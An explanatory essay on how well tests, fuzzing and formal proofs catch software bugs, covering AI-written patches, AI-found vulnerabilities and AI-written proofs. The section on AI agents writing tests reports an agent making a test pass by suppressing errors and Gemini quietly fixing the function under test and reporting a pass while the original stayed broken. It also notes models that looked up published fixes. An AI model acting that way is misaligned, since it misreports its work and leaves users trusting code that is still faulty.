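A test suite checks only the requirements that someone wrote a test for. Maintainers also care whether a change fits the rest of the code, and they may notice mistakes that the tests missed. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how much difference this makes. METR, which evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests as if they were deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each change.

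The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or with their own earlier decisions, so METR expressed each model's results as a share of what the human repairs achieved. On that scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

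The reviewers rejected some changes for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions, which this report does not count as defects. They rejected others because the changes broke something else or did not solve the original problem, although every test had passed. The reviewers lacked the automated checks they normally use, and the agents, unlike human contributors, had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later models may do better.

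METR found little sign of the wrongful rejections that OpenAI reported. It showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 problems, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one of those problems. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI examined only problems on which a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to be the reason. METR included models as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and weaker models more often fail because their code is wrong. METR's sample was also small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

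### Security patches

The usual way to test a vulnerability repair is to rerun the known attack. If the attack now fails and the ordinary tests still pass, the repair counts as a success. This is a very weak test of a security property because it tries only one attack, which whoever wrote the repair knew in advance.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, found that most research on automatic repair judges a patch by whether it blocks the known attack and passes the project's existing tests. They collected 209 vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects, along with the new tests the projects' developers had written when they fixed each one. Three AI repair systems then produced patches. More than 40% of the patches that passed both of the usual checks failed the developers' new tests.

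One example is a bug in `range()`, a function in the programming language PHP that lists the values between two ends. The code gave each kind of argument a number, including 5 for a decimal and 6 for text, and recognised mixed pairs by checking whether their numbers added up to less than 12. But one kind of argument had the number 7, so pairing it with a decimal gave 12, and PHP treated the decimal as text and crashed. The developers corrected the comparison so that PHP handles such pairs as numbers. An AI system instead added a check that stops with an error message unless both arguments are text. Both repairs prevented the crash and passed PHP's existing suite of about 18,700 tests. But the developers' new test asks for the range from 9.9 to '0' and expects the ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9, and the AI system's repair gives an error instead.

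That patch did stop the crash, so failing the new tests doesn't always mean the program is still vulnerable. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that developers' tests can also enforce a preferred strategy or coding convention, the same strictness that OpenAI objected to in SWE-bench. Their 40% therefore measures how many patches differ from what the developers intended, and some of those differences are harmless.

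*P2Patch* (2026) tests the security of the repairs more directly by attacking the patched program again. In 41% of runs, the system produced a patch that blocked the original attack but later failed to block a different attack on the same vulnerability. Testing only against the original attack would have missed these failures.

The most widely reported result comes from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Each model made 540 attempts at each vulnerability, with different tools and instructions of varying quality, some deliberately wrong. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked for the published repair.

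1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of the remaining 6,080 patches fixed the vulnerability without other damage. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, created a new one, or both. With carefully checked guidance, the share of clean fixes rose to 31%, and with wrong guidance it fell to 15%. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gave a success rate of 47%, which seems to include the patches that changed the program's behaviour.

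These figures describe hard cases, because the researchers picked vulnerabilities whose repair required changes in several places. Many of the failed patches blocked only some of the routes to the flaw, and more than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, for instance, user input could reach a component that executes whatever it receives. Both models often filtered out certain characters but left the component in place, so input written differently might still reach it.

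flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) criticizes the study's oracle because the two models under test also graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' own only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability Copy Fail, the graders compared each patch with an official fix that contained a bug, which the maintainers corrected one commit later. The models' patches reproduced that bug 248 times, and the graders detected 24 of those cases. Hussain's *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) adds that the study contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier work on the same question.

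The criticism is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but not to think the models did better than reported, because the grading mistakes flyingpenguin documents mostly made bad patches look good. If the graders had counted all 224 missed Copy Fail bugs as clean repairs, correcting that would lower the clean share from 26.0% to about 22%. It is harder to say whether 26% is a poor result, because the study did not give human engineers the same task.

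People often fail at it too. flyingpenguin notes that the first human repair was defective in both of the projects where the paper allows a check. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines open-source vulnerabilities that took more than one patch to repair. In one of its cases, CVE-2018-7191, the developers' first patch added a check on device names that created a new vulnerability, which a later patch had to fix. Researchers often treat code as safe once its maintainers have patched it, and grade other repairs against it. The graders in the 1Password study did this with Copy Fail, so a patch that copied the maintainers' bug could pass as correct.

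## What do property-based testing and fuzzing add?

Programmers who write tests by hand can include only the inputs they think of, so a case they overlooked in the code is often missing from the tests too. Property-based testing and fuzzing reduce this problem by generating inputs automatically, often millions of them. Nobody can work out the expected answer for each one, so the tester needs an oracle, which is a check that works for every input. The oracle can be a property that every correct output has, a second program whose output should match, or just the rule that the program must not crash.

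### Testing a sorting function

A hand-written test of a sorting function supplies one list, such as [1, 3, 2], and the expected answer, [1, 2, 3]. For a property-based test, the programmer instead writes a *generator*, which produces random lists of whole numbers, and a property, such as "no number in the output is smaller than the one before it". A tool such as Hypothesis, widely used for Python, runs the function on each generated list and checks that the output has the property.

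That property is too weak. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues use this property to introduce the technique in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, and Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* repeats it as a way to expose bugs in AI-written code. Both show it beside an ordinary hand-written test that would catch the empty list.

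The programmer therefore has to add that the output has the same elements as the input. This is easy to get slightly wrong. In an earlier paper by the same team, *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), the instructions for an AI testing agent suggest the property `set(sort(x)) == set(x)`. A Python set ignores repeats, so a function that turns [5, 5, 2] into [2, 5] would pass. The full requirement is that each number occurs as often in the output as in the input.

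Suppose the function does drop repeats, and the generator produces [17, −4, 902, 17, 0]. The output is missing one 17, so the test fails. The tool then *shrinks* the input by simplifying the list in small steps, keeping each change only if the test still fails. It can remove −4, 902 and 0, which leaves [17, 17]. Removing either 17 makes the test pass, so the tool keeps both and tries smaller numbers. Changing only one of them also makes the test pass, but the test still fails when both are changed to 0. The programmer receives [0, 0], which makes the cause much easier to see than the original list.

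A poor generator might never have produced a failing list. If it made lists of ten numbers by choosing uniformly at random from all 32-bit integers, only about one list in 95 million would contain a repeat. Good generators therefore produce small numbers, repeats and extreme values far more often than uniform sampling would.

Some properties can be tested even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, sin(π − x) must equal sin(x), apart from rounding. Another common choice is the *round trip*, which checks that decrypting an encrypted message returns the original. This test catches many mistakes, but a program that leaves every message unencrypted also passes.

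### How a fuzzer finds its way into a program

A fuzzer usually checks only that the program doesn't crash. Many memory errors don't cause a crash, so testers often add a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. Without such a tool, a fuzzer could have triggered Heartbleed and recorded a pass, because the server normally kept running and sent a reply.

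Purely random input rarely gets far into a program. If a video player rejects every file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes, only one random file in 4.3 billion gets past that check. A *coverage-guided* fuzzer starts with a few sample files, alters them at random, and records which parts of the program each file reaches. When an altered file reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further.

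If the player checks the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte takes the program further, so the fuzzer can find them separately. This takes about 256 tries per byte if the fuzzer is varying the right one, or roughly 1,000 in all. If the player compares all four at once, a file with three correct bytes gets no further than a file with none, so the fuzzer has to guess all four together. Some fuzzers avoid this problem by copying values from the program's own comparisons into their inputs.

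### Testing against a reference program

*Differential testing* uses a second program as the oracle. The tester gives both programs the same input and compares their outputs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Amazon Web Services combined this with formal proof. Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. The team wrote the production version in Rust and a much shorter model of its main parts in the proof assistant Lean. They proved properties of the model, for example that a rule forbidding a request always overrides rules that permit it. They then compared the model with the Rust code on millions of generated inputs, running each test for six hours a day.

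Work on the proofs exposed 4 bugs. Generated tests exposed 21, of which 10 came from comparing the two versions and 11 from checking properties of the Rust code. These counts don't show that testing is the better method, because the proofs covered only the model, while 8 of the 21 bugs came from tests of the parser and formatter, and the parser had no model. Before the team had finished proving that rules approved by Cedar's validator never cause type errors, tests of that property found 3 bugs.

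The proofs also revealed a bug that the tests missed, which made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Lean requires a proof that recursive functions always finish, and the team found the bug while working on that proof. A random generator was extremely unlikely to produce an input that triggered it. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their tests missed, including this one. The generators failed to produce the triggers for three of them. Another three involved malformed input, which the generators did not systematically create, and the last three were in functions that the tests never called.

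A difference between two programs does not show which one is wrong. In one case, the Lean model wrongly rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured text length in different units. (The letter "é", for instance, is one character but usually two bytes.) The team decided the feature would confuse users and dropped it.

The team also had to improve the generators. Rules generated independently of an application's data mostly refer to things that don't exist, so they test little except the error handling. The team therefore generated a description of the data first, then matching data, then rules and requests that referred to it. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in these rules were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced the share to 9.7%.

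### Planting faults to test the tests

A team can measure how much its tests catch by planting faults in the program. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests again. If the tests fail on 80 of 100 such *mutants*, the other 20 may show where the tests are weak. For example, a mutated sorting function that returns an empty list would pass a test that checks only the order property.

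Some surviving mutants are harmless. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in a sorting function may only swap equal numbers, which doesn't affect the output. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can recognise every such mutant. Like coverage, mutation testing is little help in finding missing checks.

*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) uses mutants to grade *assertions* written by language models. An assertion is a statement inside a program that must be true whenever the program reaches that point. A useful one holds when the program is correct and fails when it is faulty. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the largest of the three models tested, scored 0.90 out of 1 for valid syntax and 0.63 for assertions that held on correct runs, but only 0.26 for rejecting mutants. One example of a weak assertion is that a list's length is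 at least zero, which is true of every list. The three models are small and date from 2024, and current ones probably do better.

### When an AI agent writes the tests

Thinking of good properties is hard, which is one reason programmers use property-based testing less than ordinary tests. Maaz and colleagues gave this task to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. It read the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages, proposed properties, tested them with Hypothesis, and wrote a report when it judged a failure to be a real bug. Across 933 modules, it produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

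Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports. They judged 56% valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. The share of valid reports among all 984 may be lower, because the sample came only from the 80% that Claude had scored highest. The reviewers' initial judgements agreed only modestly, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Ranking the reports made valid ones considerably easier to find. Claude gave 21 reports full marks under a revised scoring scheme, and the reviewers judged 18 of those valid and 17 worth sending.

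The team sent five reports to maintainers, who merged fixes for three. In NumPy, Python's main numerical library, a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, though that distribution has no negative values. Claude found the bug but proposed the wrong fix. The researchers traced the bug to a subtraction of nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error, and rewrote the calculation. Replacing every negative result with zero would also have satisfied the property but left the other results inaccurate.

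In another of the five, the property was wrong. The agent tested whether a date library always placed Easter on a Sunday, and found years in which it didn't. But the library was giving dates in the Julian calendar, and a date that is a Sunday in that calendar usually falls on another weekday when read as a Gregorian date. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended but conceded that it was confusing.

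An agent can also undermine its own test. In one run that Maaz and colleagues describe, a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed errors. The agent noticed this, removed the wrapper and found a bug.

In a similar case with a worse outcome, researchers gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately flawed sorting function and asked it to write a property-based test. Gemini corrected the function while writing the test, ran the test on the corrected version and reported a pass. The original function was still broken. The researchers knew about the flaw, but someone who didn't would probably have accepted the result. A simple precaution is to run the finished test on a copy of the code that the agent cannot change.

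### Old bugs in heavily fuzzed software

In 2026, AI models found old bugs in some of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs. One is FFmpeg, which many services use to process video and which has had entire research papers written about fuzzing it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg.

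FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of 16-bit numbers recording which slice each part of the frame belongs to. The value 65,535 means "no slice". Real frames have only a handful of slices, but an attacker can build one with 65,536. Because numbering starts at 0, the last slice is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position beside that slice as part of it, and writes outside its memory. Carlini and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Coverage guidance is little help because FFmpeg runs much the same code for a frame with 60,000 slices as for one with ten.

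Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a similar bug in the Firefox browser. A very short test page could trigger it by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table, yet fuzzers missed it for years. In a single release, Mozilla fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had found, and rated 180 of them high severity.

Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD numbers the bytes it sends over a connection, and the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, where 7 is five hours before 12 but also five hours after 2. An attacker could therefore send a number that OpenBSD placed both before one point in the data and after a later one. The programmers had assumed this was impossible, and such a number crashed the machine. If the two points are 1,000 bytes apart, only about 1,000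 of the 4.3 billion possible numbers have this effect.

The AI systems found these bugs by choosing inputs differently. Mythos Preview read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and built an input to trigger it. A programmer who notices that a table holds 16-bit numbers and its counter 32-bit ones can likewise test 65,536 directly. AddressSanitizer was still the oracle for memory errors, and Mozilla built its system on its existing fuzzing tools. People could have found the bugs the same way, given enough time. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen none beyond the reach of an elite human researcher.

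A clean fuzzing record is therefore weak evidence about inputs that a fuzzer is unlikely to generate. As with hand-picked tests, the 3/n limit doesn't apply. But fuzzing probably does leave fewer bugs to find. Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, explains in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that curl had gone through years of fuzzing and scans by several other AI tools before anyone ran Mythos Preview on it. The Mythos Preview scan produced five findings. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*.

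That result did not show that curl was free of vulnerabilities. In October 2026, Stenberg (2026) announced in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the next version of curl would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of which was only the third high-severity vulnerability since 2021. He did not say whether AI tools had found them.

### What generated tests miss

Generated tests work best on defects that many inputs trigger, that break a correctly stated property, and that recur whenever the same input is run. They often miss rare triggers, such as FFmpeg's 65,536 slices, and they cannot catch anything the property allows, such as the sorting function's empty list. Timing errors are hard to catch because the code may pass a million times on the same input and then fail.

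These errors are called *race conditions*, and they occur when the result depends on the order in which two simultaneous operations carry out their steps. Suppose an account holds £100 and two withdrawals of £80 arrive together. If the bank's program checks the balance for both before it deducts either, it pays out £160. A test will always miss this error if it makes the withdrawals one after the other, and will usually miss it even if it makes them together.

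An attacker can make a rare timing bug more likely to occur. One of the Firefox bugs depended on another operation interfering while the browser copied a list of certificate hashes. The attack Mozilla describes supplied thousands of hashes so that the copying took longer, which left more time for interference. If the chance of interference were one in a million, making the copying take 1,000 times as long would raise it to about one in 1,000.

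Race conditions also disrupt shrinking. If a test passes after the tool removes part of the input, the cause could be the removal or the timing. Some tools therefore control the order operations run in and generate it as part of the input. But the number of possible orders grows quickly. Two operations of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two of 20 steps each in about 138 billion, so for most programs these tools can try only a small sample.

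## What does a formal proof of a program guarantee?

A formal proof can cover every input to a program and every order in which two long operations might interleave, because it relies on reasoning about the program instead of running it. No test suite can try them all. But the reasoning is about a mathematical model of the program, so the guarantee applies to the running program only as far as the model matches the machine, and only to code inside the verification boundary.

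### How to prove a program correct

Binary search, the method from Java's standard library, is short enough to prove in full. Suppose the list `a` has n items, numbered from 0, and the program is looking for `x`:

```
1  low = 0;  high = n - 1
2  while low <= high:
3      mid = (low + high) / 2          // rounded down
4      if a[mid] == x:  return mid
5      if a[mid] < x:   low  = mid + 1
6      else:            high = mid - 1
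7  return -1                           // x is not in the list
```

In the list [2, 5, 8, 12, 20], a search for 12 first checks the 8, discards it and everything before it, and then finds the 12.

The specification has a *precondition*, which must be true when the program starts, and a *postcondition*, which must be true when it returns. Here the precondition is that the list is in ascending order. The postcondition is that a returned position holds x and that the program returns −1 only if x is not in the list.

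Nobody knows in advance how often the loop will run, so a proof can't go through the passes one at a time. It uses a *loop invariant* instead, a statement that is true every time the program reaches line 2. For this program, the invariant is that low is never below 0, that high is never above n − 1, and that if x is in the list at all, it lies somewhere from low to high. A tool can turn these statements into *proof obligations*, the logical claims that must all be true for the program to be correct:

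1. The invariant holds at the start, because the range from 0 to n − 1 is the whole list.
2. If the invariant holds before a pass, it holds afterwards. When a[mid] is less than x, every earlier item is too, because the list is sorted, so the program can safely discard them. The same argument works in the other direction.
3. If the loop ends on line 2, low is greater than high. No positions remain where x could be, so −1 is the right answer.
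4. The loop does end, because each pass removes at least the middle item from the range.

The program must also never read outside the list, which requires that

if low ≤ high, then low ≤ ⌊(low + high) / 2⌋ ≤ high,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is true because the average of two numbers lies between them, and rounding down can't take it below low, which is a whole number.

In practice, software does much of this work. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the work is usually divided. Automatic solvers handle simple obligations, typically by searching for values that make a claim false and showing that none exist. For harder obligations, people use a proof assistant such as Rocq. They enter commands, called *tactics*, that split the goal into smaller goals until none are left. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the finished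 proof.

Solvers save effort, but they are unpredictable. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), it is easy to write an obligation that keeps a solver running for hours with no sign of whether it will finish. A kernel needs a complete proof, but people have to trust much less code than with a solver. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) puts a suitable kernel at a few thousand lines. De Moura is the chief architect of Lean, so he has an interest in the argument, but the principle is sound. If the kernel has no faults, it doesn't matter whether a person, a solver or an untrustworthy AI found the proof.

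Writing such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Tu and colleagues cite 22 person-years for the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system. The proofs for the C compiler CompCert took six person-years and 100,000 lines of Rocq, eight times the length of the compiler.

### A proof about a model

The proof above treats low and high as ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit. In Java they are 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If someone searches a huge list between positions 1.5 billion and 1.6 billion, the sum on line 3 should be 3.1 billion, but it wraps around to −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, which is not a position in any list.

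Every step of the proof is correct, but the proof is about a model of the program that omits the machine's limit on the size of integers. The average of two whole numbers always lies between them, but a 32-bit processor can compute an "average" that doesn't, because the sum of the two numbers can exceed that limit.

Specifying 32-bit arithmetic in the obligation would have exposed the bug, because a solver could have returned low = 1.5 billion and high = 1.6 billion as a counterexample. The programmer could then have computed the middle as low + (high − low) / 2, which gives 1.55 billion here and never exceeds high. The programmer could also have added the precondition that the list has at most 2^30 items. The sum of low and high then can't exceed 2^31 − 2, which fits in a signed 32-bit integer.

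The philosopher James Fetzer thought that no improvement to the model could completely close this gap. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that an algorithm can be proved correct because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer belongs to the physical world. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

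*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a reply by ten computer scientists, called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying that researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware and had often written about the limits of their proofs. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two of the field's founders, had made such claims in works he had cited. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is never conclusive. He also denied having called program proofs useless, but complained that people might pursue them in the false belief that they guarantee performance.

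Both sides accepted that a proof cannot unconditionally guarantee how a physical machine will behave, so they disagreed less than their tone suggests. Fetzer was right about this, but an engineer's calculation that a bridge will stand has the same limit, and people still find such calculations useful. His critics were right that researchers can extend proofs to compilers and chip designs, which removes some of the assumptions. Neither argument shows how often the remaining assumptions fail, so people have to test verified systems to find out.

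### What testers found in verified systems

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of those compilers was CompCert, where the bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover. *Finding and Understanding Bugs*, in a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), reports that CompCert had no bugs in its middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster, while all the other compilers did. After about six CPU-years of testing, the researchers could not find a single mistranslation in CompCert's development version of early 2011, though the same tests had found mistranslations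 in every other compiler.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each prototype lets several computers keep copies of the same data and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs, with 11 in the *shim layer* (the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk), 3 in the verification tools and 2 in the specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, although mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs.

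One of the bugs was in Chapar, which is meant to guarantee that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Suppose Alice sets her entry to "NA", then changes it to a question, and Bob posts an answer. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If a second copy of Alice's first update arrived late, a server would apply it again and overwrite the question with "NA". Carol would then see Bob's answer but not Alice's question.

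Bugs in the verification tools can be worse, because they may invalidate the proof. In IronFleet, interrupting the verification tool could make it accept an incorrect program.

The specifications, shim layers and supporting scripts typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted computing base, which also includes the operating system and the verifier. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for this small part, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They did not look for bugs in the operating system or the hardware, so their count doesn't show that either is safe to trust.

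### A compression library built and proved by AI

People wrote those systems, but AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. According to De Moura, an agent first wrote a readable version in Lean and ran zlib's existing tests on it. The agent then proved that, for any data smaller than one gibibyte (2^30 bytes) and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. The size limit was only there to make the proof easier, and in a later version of the theorem, shown in slides from Lean's developers, the caller chooses it.

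*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to find bugs in a program verified with Lean. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, in case knowing about the proofs made it give up too soon. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, using tools such as AddressSanitizer to detect memory errors. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside it.

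One was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. A 156-byte ZIP file can set n to 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number. The sum then wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and tries to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. This is the same kind of overflow as in the binary search bug, but in code that every Lean proof assumes is correct. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

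The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. No theorems covered that part. The code took the size of a compressed file from the archive's header without checking it against the size of the archive. A tiny archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. Heartbleed came from the same omission, but it leaked data instead of causing a crash.

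The verified code's clean record is impressive, but the theorem about compression probably explains only part of it, because Lean's type system prevents most memory errors in any Lean program. The theorem adds a guarantee that the original data can be recovered after compression, which a fuzzer looking for crashes would not have tested. It does not guarantee that the compressed data are smaller, so a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged could satisfy it.

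### The dispute over libcrux

In CompCert and lean-zip, it was fairly clear which parts had proofs. A dispute over libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, shows what can happen when it isn't. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities that Cryspen's verification did not prevent. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a 32-bit message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library reused numbers that must never repeat with the same key. With some ciphers, this lets an attacker forge messages.

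The other four were in specifications and proofs. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, details three of them. ("CE Labs" is Symbolic Software's name for Cryspen.) All three concern ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers.

One is a rounding error. ML-KEM restores a compressed number x by multiplying it by 3,329 and dividing by 2^d, where d is the number of bits used to store it. To round to the nearest whole number, the formula must add half the divisor before dividing. Cryspen's specification always added 1,664, which is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the formula for compression. For d = 4 and x = 0, the specification gives 1,664 / 16 = 104, but the right answer is 0. The error is serious, although at d = 11 the two formulas still agree for about 69% of inputs, so Symbolic Software overstates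 it in claiming that the specification is wrong for every input at all five values of d it lists.

Another part of the specification added two quantities in different mathematical forms, which is a little like adding metres to feet. In both cases the error was in the specification, and the program that people run was correct. "Vulnerabilities" is therefore too strong a word for them, since nobody could use them to attack the library. The third error was in a proof, which falsely stated that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit into a single bit. Somebody had apparently copied the statement from the proof for one-bit numbers without changing it.

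A working checker should have rejected all of this. A program that correctly returns 0 can't satisfy a specification that requires 104. According to Symbolic Software, the checker never examined the relevant proofs, because the project's default settings made it accept slow or unfinished parts without checking them. A status page nevertheless listed the code with the false statement as fully verified. If Symbolic Software is right, these three errors occurred because nobody had run the proofs, and they aren't evidence that checked proofs are unreliable. The fourth error, a wrong definition of multiplication in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, is more worrying for proofs that people do run. Other proofs took the definition as an axiom, and a checker accepts axioms without proof, even false ones.

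*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives the view of Cryspen, which Bhargavan co-founded. He wrote it in February, after Kobeissi had published his first findings but before the four errors were public. He stresses that proofs cover only the verified parts, and that users must also trust the compiler and the verification tools. His best evidence is HACL*, an older cryptographic library that he helped build and that Firefox and Linux use. It contains 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources. In nine years, the team twice found errors in its specifications, but users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified code that connect the library to particular machines.

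Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software published the three errors it had found the same day and attributed both specification errors to Bhargavan. Bhargavan says that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software says that no automated process ever runs the slow proofs. Both statements could be true if by "verification" Bhargavan means a run with the default settings.

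Cryspen does not seem to have answered the four findings directly in public. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which strongly takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". That remark is about how Cryspen told users about the bugs, not about its proofs. Symbolic Software isn't neutral either, since it sells cryptographic audits and later released a competitor to hpke-rs, but the claims about the specification are easy to check by hand.

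Even a proof that runs may be about the wrong model of the program. Cryspen uses the tool hax to translate Rust code into F*, the language of its proofs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* presents five small programs written to expose gaps in that translation. They are demonstrations, not bugs found in libcrux, and F* fully accepted three of them. In one, the translated model stops when a sum is too large, but the released program wraps around and continues with a wrong number, as binary search did. Another uses the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates the bits of its data by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. F* had no definition of rotation, so it would also have accepted rotations by 15, 11, 7 and 6. Symbolic Software also found that hax works properly for code with simple loops and arithmetic.

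### What AI can now prove

Proofs are quickly becoming easier to write. ImperialViolet describes a program in Lean that decompresses Zstandard files. The program relies on a table of numbered states, each belonging to a symbol such as a letter. The table works only if, for each symbol, every state in the table can be reached from exactly one of that symbol's states. In one 16-state example, the letter B has five states, which can lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. These ranges include every state from 0 to 15 exactly once, so the table works for B.

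Zstandard's published standard includes three sample tables for testing, whereas several language models proved the property, along with three others, for every table the program can build. This took them about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. But they had to change the code to make it easier to prove, and the finished program was ten times slower than the usual one. ImperialViolet also tried to use AI to prove that fast machine code matched its Lean version, but succeeded only for tiny functions.

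Benchmark results vary widely. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three AI agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 small problems. For each problem, the agent writes a specification and a program, then proves that the specification is equivalent to a reference specification and that the program satisfies the reference. In the benchmark's original evaluation, the best system completed 1 of the 161 problems. The new agents completed up to 59, but they had more tools than the earlier systems, which were limited to ten minutes per problem. Many of the remaining failures occurred because about half of the reference specifications were wrong. The best agent wrote a program and proved it correct on 92.3% of the problems with a sound reference.

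Amrollahi and colleagues found much lower rates. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a program with a complete proof for 15% of the tasks in the benchmark Verina, and GPT-5.1 did so for 19%. In VeriBench, both models succeeded on fewer than 1% of the tasks. Sosso and colleagues used the same Claude model, so the model alone doesn't explain the difference. Sosso and colleagues' agents could search Lean's libraries and inspect a half-finished proof. Amrollahi and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts at each proof but gave the model only the error messages from failed attempts. The tasks also differ, so it is hard to know how much the tools helped.

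Ordinary C code is harder. Tu and colleagues built an agent that works with Rocq and tested it on obligations from C programs in a verification competition. It proved 30.9% of them, compared with 48.0% of a set of purely mathematical statements. On memory-management code from Linux, it proved 12 obligations. Obligations from real code tend to include many facts about number ranges and earlier branches, most of them irrelevant to the proof. One such obligation took the agent 59 attempts, 48 of which failed, but less than three minutes in total.

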